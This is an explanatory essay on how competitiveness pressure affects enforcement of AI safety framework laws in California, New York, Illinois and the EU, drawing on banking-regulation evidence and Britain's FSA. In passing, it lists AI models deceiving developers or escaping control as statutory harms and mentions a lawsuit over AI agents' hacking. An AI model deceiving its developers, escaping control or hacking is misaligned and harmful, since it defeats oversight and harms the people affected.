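# Competitiveness pressure on regulators and the enforcement of AI safety framework laws

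## What publish-and-follow AI laws require and who enforces them

Competitiveness pressure on a regulator is any duty, threat or argument based on the idea that strictness will drive business or technological leadership elsewhere. Banks have made this argument to financial regulators for decades, and AI companies and politicians now make it to the officials who enforce a new kind of law, called here a publish-and-follow law. Such a law requires a company that builds the most capable AI models to publish a document, usually called a safety framework, that explains how the company assesses and limits severe risks from those models. The company must then follow its framework, and it violates the law if it departs from the framework or misstates its compliance.

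California enacted the first of these laws in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed, and the European Union achieves a similar result by different means. The American laws provide for little supervision, meaning a regulator's ongoing examination of a firm. Companies submit reports and summaries, and officials may or may not act on them. Much therefore depends on enforcement, meaning formal action on a suspected breach, such as an investigation, order, lawsuit or fine.

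### Broad standards, written by the company

Principles-based regulation relies on broad standards whose meaning the regulated firm and the regulator settle case by case. A duty to drive with due care is a standard of this kind. It demands more in fog than in sunshine, and somebody has to decide afterwards how much care was due. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour, by contrast, is a precise rule that the driver and the police officer can both check on a dial. Britain's Financial Services Authority, which oversaw the country's banks before the 2008 crisis, was well known for using principles-based regulation, and one of its principles required firms to conduct their business "with due skill, care and diligence".

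The method is attractive because detailed rules go out of date, and a firm can obey their letter while defeating their purpose. But the regulator has to make the judgements and defend each one against a firm that knows its own business better than the regulator does.

Under publish-and-follow laws, the company also writes the standard. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards for models that reach them, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law leaves the choice of specific thresholds and safeguards to the developer.

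Publish-and-follow laws let each company decide how precise its framework is, and a company that expects enforcement has a reason to write loosely. If a company instead made precise, testable promises, enforcement would be a simple check of whether it kept them, and the law would arguably not be principles-based regulation.

Legislators had reason to choose this design. The leading developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, as SB 53's findings acknowledge, and California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and industry texts by the think tank CSIS, concludes that the most demanding proposals failed while modest ones modelled on industry practice became law.

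### Four regimes

The three state laws share most of their definitions. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" one also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control.

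Only large developers need a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each of the three statutes applies only to large developers, so smaller ones can't be fined under it for breaching these duties.

New York's law is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form in March 2026. Illinois's SB 315 became the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* the same year.

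| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Who needs a framework | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk that sign the Code's safety chapter |
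| Duty to follow it | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit, with a yearly outside audit | Indirect, through duties to assess and reduce risk |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the Code adds deadlines by severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
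| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General, with the state emergency agency | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| How the enforcer takes office | Election | Election | Election | Appointment |

All three states also require incidents that threaten imminent death or serious injury to be reported to a suitable public authority within 24 hours.

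New York and California require frameworks that cover the same topics, but the wording of the requirements differs. A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks as identical, but a New York official could more easily argue that a vague framework itself falls short of the law. New York's new office can also write regulations, and may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

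From 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviation. The Attorney General, who enforces the law, receives a redacted copy, which provides an outside expert's written opinion before the office spends any of its own money. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither New York nor California requires such an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). CSIS found that drafts of both states' bills had included a third-party check, which legislators removed.

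The EU's AI Act instead puts duties directly on providers of general-purpose AI models, those that can perform a wide range of tasks, and heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the Commission can designate smaller models as well. It also covers a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers of systemic-risk models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models, and they may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance.

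Companies that sign the code's safety chapter commit to writing and implementing a safety framework. A signatory that departs from its framework weakens its most convenient proof that it meets the Act's duties, though it breaks no express rule against departing, unlike in California. The Commission must then decide whether the company meets those duties in some other way. The delays the EU adopted in 2026 concern other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

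The enforcers differ in how independent they are from governments that want an AI industry. In all three states, voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, who cannot dismiss the attorney general. The agencies that receive incident reports are closer to the governor, who appoints their heads. State governments also promote AI. California's SB 53 opens with a finding that the state leads the world in AI innovation, and it provides for a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, if the legislature provides the money. New York's Act exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium that the state helped to set up. Attorneys general do not run these programmes. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission both enforces the law, through its AI Office, and runs the policy for building up Europe's AI industry. National governments nominate the Commission's members, and the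 European Parliament approves them.

### One suspected breach, from signal to sanction

Suppose a large developer's framework contains this clause: "Before releasing a model that could substantially help a cyberattacker, we will apply safeguards proportionate to risk." The company's tests show that a new model could give such help. Its safety staff recommend filtering dangerous requests, checking heavy users' identities and monitoring accounts. But a rival is about to launch and the filter slows the product, so the company releases the model with monitoring alone.

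If a company breaks its own framework, someone outside the company has to find out before the law can be enforced. In California, a breach that hasn't yet harmed anyone is probably not a "critical safety incident", so the company wouldn't have to report it within 15 days. The definition covers death or injury after a theft of weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An earlier draft of SB 53 was broader, but late amendments narrowed some incident categories to those that actually result in harm, according to a legislative analysis for the California Legislature.

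A violation is most likely to come to light through an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of such incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General with reasonable cause. When it releases the model, the company must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the steps it took to fulfil the framework, and an attentive reader might notice signs of a violation there.

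How a report of an incident would reach the enforcer depends on the state. In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review the report and "may" send it to other agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. A developer could therefore report an incident on time and the office could legally decide not to forward it. New York's office "shall consider" passing reports to the Attorney General, while in Illinois the Attorney General receives them directly.

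The enforcer next needs documents, especially the safety staff's recommendation and any written reply from managers. The company may redact the framework it publishes, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 creates no special power to demand documents, so California's Attorney General would have to rely on the office's general powers to investigate businesses.

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission has a dedicated power to request any information necessary to assess compliance, and a provider can be fined just for answering misleadingly. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats these requests as the foundation of the scheme, since the office can judge little without reliable information. The Commission can also obtain access to the model and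 evaluate it.

Someone then has to interpret the clause and decide whether the safeguard the company applied was proportionate. That depends on how likely a serious attack is, how much damage it would do, how much danger the model adds beyond what attackers can already do, and how much the missing filter would have helped. Experts can disagree about every one of these. The enforcer must also decide whether to rely on the company's own assessment at the time of release or a later one by an outsider. If the company's file contains a memo that rates the danger as low, the Attorney General has to show that the memo was wrong or that nobody believed it.

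By contrast, the clause could have read, "We will not release such a model until an outside laboratory confirms that our filter blocks 99% of test attacks." The developer in the example would have breached that promise on the day of release, and the breach would be easy to prove because it depends only on whether the laboratory had confirmed the result.

The state laws excuse a misleading statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but they do not extend that exception to a company that departs from its framework. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement. A Californian developer may, however, rewrite its framework, though it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If the company weakened a relevant clause around the time of a release, the enforcer has to determine which version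 was in force and whether the justification is sound.

Even if the Attorney General concludes that the company probably broke its promise, SB 53 does not require the office to sue. The case would need costly experts, and a judge might adopt the company's reading of "proportionate", which other developers could then copy into their own frameworks. The same lawyers also have other cases with identifiable victims. The decision to sue therefore depends on enforcement appetite, which is an enforcer's readiness to open and pursue cases that its powers and the evidence would allow.

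In each state, only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. New York and Illinois also expressly bar private suits for violations. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California has no such express bar and lets employees sue over retaliation.

The European Commission has at least as much discretion. Under *Article 93*, it may request corrective measures "where necessary and appropriate". If a company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission may make them binding and declare that no grounds for action remain. This could be an excellent outcome that puts the missing filter in place within weeks and avoids years of litigation. It could equally let the Commission close an awkward case on easy terms, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which has happened.

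EU sanctions are much heavier than California's. California's penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation; the legislative analysis shows that late amendments cut that ceiling from $10 million. SB 53 doesn't provide for an order to withdraw a model, although the state's other laws remain available. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and its fines, under the European Commission's *Article 101*, can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million, while a single maximum Californian penalty would be roughly 0.005% of turnover. A million-dollar penalty will not deter such a company by itself. A public finding that it broke its own safety promise, or a court ruling on what the promise meant, might deter it, but either would require someone to bring a case.

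These laws leave many separate judgements to one official, and other people can see little of them. Some discretion is normal, since prosecutors everywhere choose their cases and nobody could sensibly require a lawsuit over every loose sentence in a safety document. But California exempts incident reports and employees' reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals. An attorney general who drops the case of the missing filter breaks no rule, and the public may never learn that the case existed. How will enforcers use this discretion when people with power over their budget, career or legal authority insist that acting will lose a race?

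## How competitiveness pressure enters the decision to enforce

An enforcer who suspects that an AI company broke its safety framework has to decide whether a case is worth bringing. In a simple model, the enforcer acts when

q × B > C + R

Here q is the chance of winning, B is the value of winning, C is the money and staff time the case takes, and R is the political harm the enforcer expects to suffer for bringing it. Competitiveness pressure can change any of the four terms.

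Most of this model comes from Posner's *The Behavior of Administrative Agencies* (1972), which assumed that an agency values a case at its public benefit multiplied by the chance of winning, and divides a limited budget among its cases accordingly. The model helped explain why the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices in the United States, spent about a third as much on textile and fur cases as on all its other labelling and advertising cases. Little was at stake in the textile and fur cases, but special statutes made the violations easy to prove. Posner's model has no term for political cost, so R is an addition.

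### Why a vague standard makes a case fragile

Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning a case is worth $10 million to the public and bringing it costs $4 million. If the company broke a precise promise, such as a pledge to have an outside laboratory test its filter, the enforcer might have a 90% chance of winning. The case is then worth $9 million, or $5 million more than it costs. If the company promised only "proportionate" safeguards, the chance might be 50%, and the case is worth just $1 million more than it costs. If suing would also cause political trouble that the enforcer would pay $2 million to avoid, the enforcer still sues over the laboratory test but drops the case about proportionate safeguards.

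So it takes very little pressure to stop the enforcement of a vague standard. Vagueness can also raise C, through the cost of experts.

Winning a case over a vague clause may be worth more than winning one over a clear clause, because the court would settle what the vague clause means and other companies would take notice. Posner observed that a case has little value as a precedent where the law is already settled. But a loss also sets a precedent, and losing the first case could leave a new law weaker than if nobody had sued. A cautious office might therefore wait for a strong first case even without political pressure.

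The enforcer faces this decision when it opens an inquiry, again when it demands documents, and again when it files suit. A confidential inquiry takes few resources and provokes little opposition, so most of R arises when the case becomes public. An enforcer under pressure may therefore investigate often but rarely sue.

### Seven channels of pressure

**A statutory duty.** A legislature can write competitiveness into the regulator's mandate, either as a have-regard duty, which requires the regulator to take it into account, or as a secondary objective, which the regulator must advance only so far as its primary objectives allow. Either one lowers B, because harm to the industry now officially counts against a win. It can also raise C, because staff must document that they considered competitiveness, and lower q if the company can argue in court that they didn't.

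According to the economic theory of agents with several tasks, even a weak duty might have a large effect. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the theory in 1991 for workers whose pay depends on measured results. Such workers neglect tasks that are hard to measure or that make their other work harder. In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) applied this to government agencies and concluded that they underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. America's Food and Drug Administration, for instance, must approve good drugs quickly and keep unsafe ones off the market.

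An AI regulator with a competitiveness duty would be in a similar position, because it could count the AI companies and jobs in its jurisdiction but not the catastrophes that a safety case prevented. Biber argues that the distortion can arise even when industry hasn't captured the agency and its staff share the legislature's aims. It does require politicians to reward or punish the agency for measured results, which Biber concedes they can do much less precisely than a private employer can. Some governments have taken the job of promoting an industry away from its regulator.

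The theory also contains the best argument for competitiveness duties. Tasks can be complements, meaning that work on one makes the other easier. If customers and investors prefer a jurisdiction because its companies keep their safety promises, enforcement helps competitiveness, and a duty to promote competitiveness would be a reason to enforce more. Whether the two goals conflict is an empirical question, and the answer may be different for the next year than for the next decade.

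**Budget and staff.** A smaller budget raises C, because bringing one case keeps the same lawyers from bringing another. It also lowers q if the office can't afford people who understand the technology. A threat to cut the budget over a particular case counts toward R instead.

**Appointment and dismissal.** The prospect of losing a job raises R for the official who signs the complaint. A government can also act earlier and less visibly by appointing a regulator who already doubts the value of strictness. This lowers B, and the government may never need to threaten anyone.

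Some evidence comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Congress sets its budget and the president appoints its commissioners. In *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement*, Heese (2015) found that large employers were less likely to face SEC action over their accounts, after controlling for firm size, accounting quality and political donations. The effect was stronger in presidential election years for companies based in closely contested states with many electoral votes. In *The politics of SEC enforcement or is it data mining?*, a critique of an early draft, Varma objected to how Heese defined labour intensity. SEC officials may simply care about innocent employees, as two SEC leaders suggested in public remarks, but that wouldn't explain why the effect grows in election years.

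For an elected attorney general, R can also be negative. If voters distrust AI companies, suing one may help at the next election, which would offset pressure from elsewhere.

**Threats to remove the enforcer's powers.** At the end of the 1970s, committees in both houses of Congress voted to cut the FTC's powers drastically, as Time reported in *Open Season on the FTC*. Senator John Danforth said, "If this doesn't stop them, I don't know what will." The law President Carter signed in May 1980 was milder. It curbed some of the FTC's more ambitious initiatives but left its basic enforcement powers unchanged, according to Kintner, Smith and Goldston in *The Effect of the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*. A threat like this can raise R even if the legislature never carries it out.

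State enforcers of AI law face a similar threat from federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A draft House bill of June 2026 would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This threat also lowers B, since a court ruling on a state law is worth little if Congress is about to displace that law.

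But an attorney general who expects to lose a power next year also has a reason to use it this year. Legislators, at least, were not easily deterred. ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) that more states were regulating AI six months after President Trump warned them not to.

**Retaliation against the jurisdiction.** A federal government can withhold grants from a state, and a foreign government can impose tariffs. People other than the enforcer bear most of this cost, so R depends on how easily they can pass it on to the enforcer. California's governor has little power over the Attorney General, whereas the European Commission employs both the officials who negotiate over tariffs and those who enforce the AI Act.

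**Firms' threats to leave.** A company's threat to move jobs and tax revenue elsewhere lowers B if the company would really do it, and also raises R if the public would blame the enforcer. The threat is strongest when leaving also ends the enforcer's authority over the company. American banks have long been able to change regulators by changing their charters. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) cites the mortgage lender Countrywide, which switched to a new regulator in 2007 after its existing ones had become more critical of its property appraisals and riskier loans. To escape the EU's AI Act, however, an AI developer would have to give up its European customers, because the Act covers models that a company places on the European market, wherever the company is based.

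An enforcer may sincerely think that a strict approach would let a more careless foreign rival take the lead. This belief lowers B even if nobody makes a threat. If the belief is correct, dropping the case may be the right decision, because winning it would do more harm than good. But an enforcer can rarely check the belief, because much of the evidence about the harm a delay would do and how close the rivals are comes from the company under investigation.

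### The company's side of the calculation

Companies also estimate what enforcers will do. Suppose a company gains $20 million, again an invented figure, by skipping a safeguard. A single fine at California's maximum of $1 million per violation wouldn't deter the company, even if the fine were certain. The state would have to prove more than 20 separate violations before the fines exceeded the gain.

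In the EU, the maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover would be $600 million. At a 10% chance of that fine, the expected cost is $60 million, so the company should keep a safeguard that costs about $20 million. At a 2% chance, the expected cost is $12 million, and the company would save money by skipping the safeguard. The two options cost the same at about 3.3%.

The chance that the company pays a fine depends heavily on enforcement appetite. Somebody must discover the breach, and the enforcer must decide to act and then win. If the chances of these three steps are 40%, 50% and 50%, the overall chance is 10%. If political pressure then reduces the chance that the enforcer acts from 50% to 10%, the overall chance falls to 2%, and the company drops the safeguard even though the law and the maximum fine haven't changed. A high maximum fine therefore doesn't protect against a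 loss of appetite. Appetite matters more where fines are large, because a $1 million fine wouldn't have changed the company's decision at any level of appetite.

| Invented example: skipping the safeguard gains $20 million | Chance of a fine | Expected fine | Does the fine deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | 100% | $1 million | No |
| $600 million fine | 10% | $60 million | Yes |
| $600 million fine | 2% | $12 million | No |

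These figures assume that a company that keeps the safeguard runs no risk of a fine, but under a vague standard it might still be fined. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that uncertainty about the law can lead firms to take either less or more care than the law intends. A careless firm may escape liability, which weakens its reason to comply, but each extra precaution also makes a court less likely to find against the firm, which gives it a reason to take more care.

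In their model, when the fine is fixed, the benefit of a precaution depends on how much it reduces the chance of paying that fine. If the safeguard cuts the chance of the $600 million fine from 10% to 8%, it saves the company in the example only $12 million in expected fines, and the company skips it. An enforcer therefore deters more by being predictable, so that careful companies can feel safe, than by suing at random. Firms may come to want clear standards too. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) argues that uncertainty harms firms when enforcers concentrate on the worst departures from the law.

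Where fines are small, deterrence has to come from elsewhere, and it could come from an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop. If a month's delay to a product would cost a company $300 million, even a 10% chance of an injunction that causes such a delay has an expected cost of $30 million, more than the invented gain of $20 million. The California Attorney General's Office sought both an injunction and penalties against OpenAI in November 2026. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relied on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

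Publicity may also deter violations. A company publicly found to have broken its safety promise could lose customers, insurers and staff, though the loss depends on whether they care and is hard to estimate. Investors or injured people can also use facts that the enforcer uncovered to sue the company, which may add to its losses. Even where an AI safety law bars private suits, they may still have a claim under other laws, such as those on fraud or negligence.

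### What happened when two supervisors examined the same banks

It is usually hard to show that a regulator has been lenient, because different regulators oversee different firms. American banking is a rare exception. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency. Since the mid-1990s, the two have alternated every 12 or 18 months in examining most of the smaller, healthier banks.

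Agarwal and colleagues used this rotation from 1996 to 2010 as a natural experiment. The timetable determines which supervisor examines a bank, so federal supervisors don't systematically arrive when the bank is in worse condition. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5. If state and federal supervisors consistently rate the same bank differently under the same rules, the difference must come from the supervisors.

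Federal supervisors rated banks more strictly than state supervisors did. Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades, while state supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. This fits the idea that vague standards allow the most leniency.

The researchers then asked why some states were more lenient than others, and tested three explanations against each other:

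- **Concern for the local economy** had the largest effect. When local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings grew by about 50%. A similar fall in house price growth widened it by about 20%.
- **Lack of resources** also mattered. States that spent less on training and had fewer experienced examiners were more lenient. But the number of examiners per bank made no systematic difference, and neither did the size of the budget relative to the assets under supervision.
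- **Corruption** found no support. State corruption convictions did not predict leniency. Nor did the "revolving door", in which officials go easy on firms that might later hire them: examiners in lenient states were actually less likely to move into finance.

Leniency appeared to do harm. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and banks that state supervisors had rated much more generously than federal supervisors had were more likely to get into serious trouble later. Banks' loans grew just as fast under the stricter federal supervisors, at least in the short run.

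This is strong evidence that state supervisors were softer on the same banks, but weaker evidence about their motives. The rotation was effectively random with respect to a bank's health, but unemployment was not random, and states with high unemployment may differ in other ways. The supervisors were also rating banks rather than suing them, and they were worried about local jobs, not a technological race. Even so, the finding gives some reason to doubt that enforcers will ignore economic arguments. The state supervisors became more lenient when the local economy was weak, which is also when banks are most likely to need correcting.

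Exit may have played some part. States with more lenient supervisors attracted more new banks, as one would expect if banks shop for a regulator. State supervisors were also especially lenient towards larger banks, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that this fits all three explanations, because large banks pay higher fees to state supervisors, employ more people and are harder to understand.

### Telling deterred enforcement from other causes of inaction

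In the model, political pressure deters a case when q × B is greater than C but less than C + R. The enforcer would have acted if R, the political cost, had been zero. Outsiders see only that the enforcer brought no case, which could have several other explanations.

| Explanation | Effect in the model | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness pressure | Raises R or lowers B | Cases stop after a threat, while the law, evidence and budget stay the same; domestic firms fare better than foreign ones |
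| Capture by industry | The enforcer puts the firm's interests in place of the public's | Firms with donations or personal ties fare better than similar firms without them |
| Lack of resources | Raises C, may lower q | The office also drops costly cases in other industries, and resumes them when it gets more money |
| Weak evidence | Lowers q | The office looks hard for evidence, and acts when a document or witness appears |
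| Gap in the law | Brings q close to zero | Even enforcers under no pressure bring no such cases, and some ask for amendments |
| No breach | Leaves no case to bring | Auditors and employees with full access find that companies kept their promises |

Capture is the hardest of these to separate from competitiveness pressure, because a company can make the race argument on its own behalf. The best way to tell them apart is to look at which firms benefit. Amanda Heitz and co-authors studied nearly 40 years of enforcement by the US Environmental Protection Agency and found that politically connected firms faced fewer actions and smaller fines than similar unconnected ones (Tulane's Freeman School of Business, *New study shows politically connected firms receive preferential treatment from EPA*). Competitiveness pressure should instead protect domestic firms in general, including those without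 political connections.

Cohen and Li (2020) found in *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement* that US enforcement actions against foreign firms became more likely in the year before an election, while actions against US firms did not. This suggests that politics can affect whom enforcers pursue, but it is evidence of extra cases against foreign firms, not of dropped cases against US firms.

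Lack of resources and weak evidence are hard to interpret as reasons for not enforcing, because competitiveness pressure can cause both. A legislature may have cut the enforcer's budget to punish it for an earlier case. An enforcer who doesn't want a case can also avoid collecting evidence for it, so it matters whether the office used its powers to demand documents. However, the company may be the one causing the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that California, in its lawsuit, accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

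A decision not to enforce will often have more than one cause. In the earlier example, $2 million of political trouble was enough to stop the case about "proportionate" safeguards. The case would have gone ahead without that trouble, or if the company's promise had been precise, so the pressure and the vague promise both caused the inaction.

AI law has no equivalent of the bank rotation, since its few enforcers apply different statutes to a handful of companies. The most direct evidence would be internal papers showing that staff recommended a case and their superiors refused it on competitiveness grounds. Such papers tend to come out only after a disaster. After Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in US history, a congressional investigation put much of the blame on delayed corrective action by two regulators whose oversight had been inconsistent.

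## The Financial Services Authority's competitiveness duty and the political pressure behind it

From December 2001, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had a legal duty to consider the country's competitiveness. In 2005 and 2006, ministers also publicly urged the FSA to regulate with a light touch. The duty was weak, and the ministers asked for much more than it required.

### What the Act said

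The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 set the FSA four objectives, which Oxera's *Competition Review of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2004) lists as market confidence, public awareness, consumer protection and the reduction of financial crime. Competitiveness was in a separate list, in section 2(3), of seven matters to which the FSA "must have regard", though it is sometimes called one of the four objectives. One of the seven was "the international character of financial services and markets", together with "the desirability of maintaining the competitive position of the United Kingdom". The other six were the efficient use of the FSA's resources, the responsibilities of firms' managers, the proportionality of burdens to benefits, innovation, and two points about competition between firms. Competition between firms is different from the country's competitive position.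 For example, a rule that helps small British lenders challenge large ones increases competition but may do nothing to attract a foreign bank to London.

The Act required the FSA, as far as reasonably possible, to act in a way compatible with its objectives. It required the FSA only to consider the seven matters, so the FSA could take London's competitive position into account and still choose the stricter rule.

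The duty also applied only to the FSA's "general functions", which were making rules, issuing codes, giving general guidance and setting general policy. Investigating or fining a particular bank was not a general function. A supervisor who treated one bank leniently to protect London's position could not claim that section 2(3) required it, although the section did cover a general policy of light supervision.

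According to Slaughter and May's *FSMA guide* (2021), the government had created the FSA by merging nine regulators and regarded a single regulator as central to the financial sector's success. That helps explain why competitiveness appeared in the Act. Most items on the Act's list look like restraints on a powerful new body, when the largest firms it regulated could move some of their business abroad.

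The Act required the FSA to report to the Treasury every year on how far it had met its objectives and how it had considered the seven matters, which the FSA called "principles of good regulation". The FSA turned its four objectives into three working aims: a fair deal for retail consumers, efficient and orderly markets, and its own effectiveness. Competitiveness was not among them. In a speech, *UK's Financial Services Authority* (McCarthy, 2005), the FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, reported that it had reached 31 of the 36 milestones it had set under these aims for the previous year. The FSA also had 70 service standards, such as how quickly it answered letters.

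Nobody seems to have measured whether the FSA's rules helped or harmed Britain's competitive position. Several firms told Oxera, a consultancy working for the competition authority, that they were worried about rules their foreign rivals did not face. Oxera noted that such rules could in theory help or hurt British firms, but did not investigate further.

### The speeches of May 2005

On 24 May 2005 Gordon Brown, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, launched a plan to cut the burden of regulation on business. HM Treasury's press release quotes him as promising "Not just a light touch but a limited touch." *Brown attempts to build bridges with business* (Amble, 2005) reports that he had used much the same phrase a week earlier in a speech at the annual dinner of the CBI, Britain's main business lobby.

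Under this plan, inspectors would no longer try to visit everyone, only those they had reason to suspect of a problem. Brown wanted a million fewer inspections a year, a cut of one third, and tougher penalties for persistent offenders. Most of the plan concerned local councils, tax collectors and other regulators. But Brown also said the government would look to apply the approach more widely to the FSA's work, and welcomed the FSA's thinking on how to "further reduce the burden of financial regulation".

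There is a good case for basing inspections on risk, since an inspector who visits every corner shop has less time for the dangerous factory. This approach works less well where the danger is hard to see from outside. Brown's rule was "no inspection without justification", but a regulator may have to inspect a large bank to find the problems that would justify inspecting it.

Two days later the prime minister, Tony Blair, criticised the FSA by name. His *Speech on Risk and the State* (2005) was mostly about other subjects, including school trips, vaccines and hanging baskets. It mentioned the FSA once, saying that perfectly respectable companies saw it as "hugely inhibiting of efficient business". Blair warned that a country that tried to eliminate risk would lose business to India and China. He also attacked the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on company accounts that followed the Enron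 and WorldCom scandals, saying it cost each company an average of $2.4 million extra in auditing.

Blair argued that regulators will always be too cautious, because the public blames them for any danger they miss and never rewards them for leaving a small risk alone. In the enforcement model, this blame is a political cost of failing to act, which would offset R, the cost of acting. How well the argument fits bank supervision depends on timing. A bank and its customers complain about a strict supervisor at once, but the blame for a lenient one may not come until a crash several years later, when somebody else may be in charge.

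The complaints behind Blair's remark were largely about paperwork. The trade body for independent financial advisers told the Daily Telegraph that its members had to give a client four documents before starting a conversation, according to Professional Adviser's *Trade bodies back Blair's FSA comments*. The FSA had also just started regulating some 14,000 firms that sold insurance and mortgages, nearly all of them small. A government could have cut these firms' paperwork without loosening the supervision of large banks, but Blair didn't make that distinction.

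The Centre for Policy Studies, a think tank, complained directly about competitiveness. In an open letter, it warned the FSA's chief executive that Britain could lose its lead in world finance, according to Finextra's *FSA faces withering attack over regulatory burden*.

### The FSA's reply

McCarthy wrote to Blair on 31 May to protest that the remarks were "damaging to our influence", according to Accountancy Age's *FSA slams Blair over criticism*. He also challenged Blair to produce evidence. Downing Street and the Treasury replied that Blair had only been describing how businesses saw the FSA, according to *Government Critical Of FSA* (2005), a short item on a financial adviser's website.

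The FSA at first refused to publish the letter, arguing that it needed an "open and uninhibited relationship with government" (MPA, *FSA refuses disclosure of Blair letter*). It later released all but two sentences, which Britain's information commissioner allowed it to withhold (ICO, *Financial Services Authority*, 2007).

The fullest account of the letter comes from William Black, a former American bank regulator who regards the FSA of those years as a disgrace. Black (2015) writes in *The FSA's Defense Against Blair's Attack on it Shows Why the FSA Failed* that McCarthy pointed out that the United States had 30 full-time supervisors at Citi, while the FSA had a team of six for HSBC, none of them full-time. McCarthy also said that the FSA's enforcement cases had fallen by two thirds in three years, and that it often dealt with problems by sending warning letters to chief executives. Black's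 paraphrase is hostile, but it is clear enough that McCarthy, the FSA's chairman, answered the prime minister's charge of heavy-handedness with evidence that the FSA regulated lightly.

This indicates what McCarthy thought Blair wanted to hear. It is poor evidence that Blair's speech changed anything, because the small HSBC team and the fall in enforcement both came before the speech. Earlier pressure might have caused them, or the FSA's leaders might have believed in this way of working.

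McCarthy's public speech that July was more balanced. It defended the benefits of regulation and pointed out that much of the cost came from outside the FSA, which attributed 90% of the cost of regulating general insurance brokers to the EU. But McCarthy also called the weight of new regulation a "significant hazard" and said that the FSA normally expected to make no visits to more than 90% of the firms it regulated. He had asked the industry to suggest detailed rules that the FSA could replace with broad principles, but received few suggestions. He said that many firms that praised flexibility in public preferred the certainty of detailed rules.

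In 2006 McCarthy, the FSA's chief, apologised to the City, London's financial district, for enforcement procedures that firms had found unfair. The Independent's *FSA chief McCarthy apologises to City for watchdog's 'failures'* connects the apology to a challenge that the insurer Legal & General had brought against the FSA before a tribunal. An enforcer that has treated firms unfairly ought to change its procedures, whatever ministers say. Any explanation of the FSA's later caution therefore has to allow for this dispute as well as for political pressure.

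### London and New York

By 2006 London had more than 250 foreign banks, and two thirds of the previous year's stock market flotations in Western Europe had taken place there (McCarthy, *The Future Regulation Of Financial Services*, 2006). In a March 2006 paper, the government said it wanted London to be "even more successful" (summarised in European Sources Online, *Financial services in London*, 2006).

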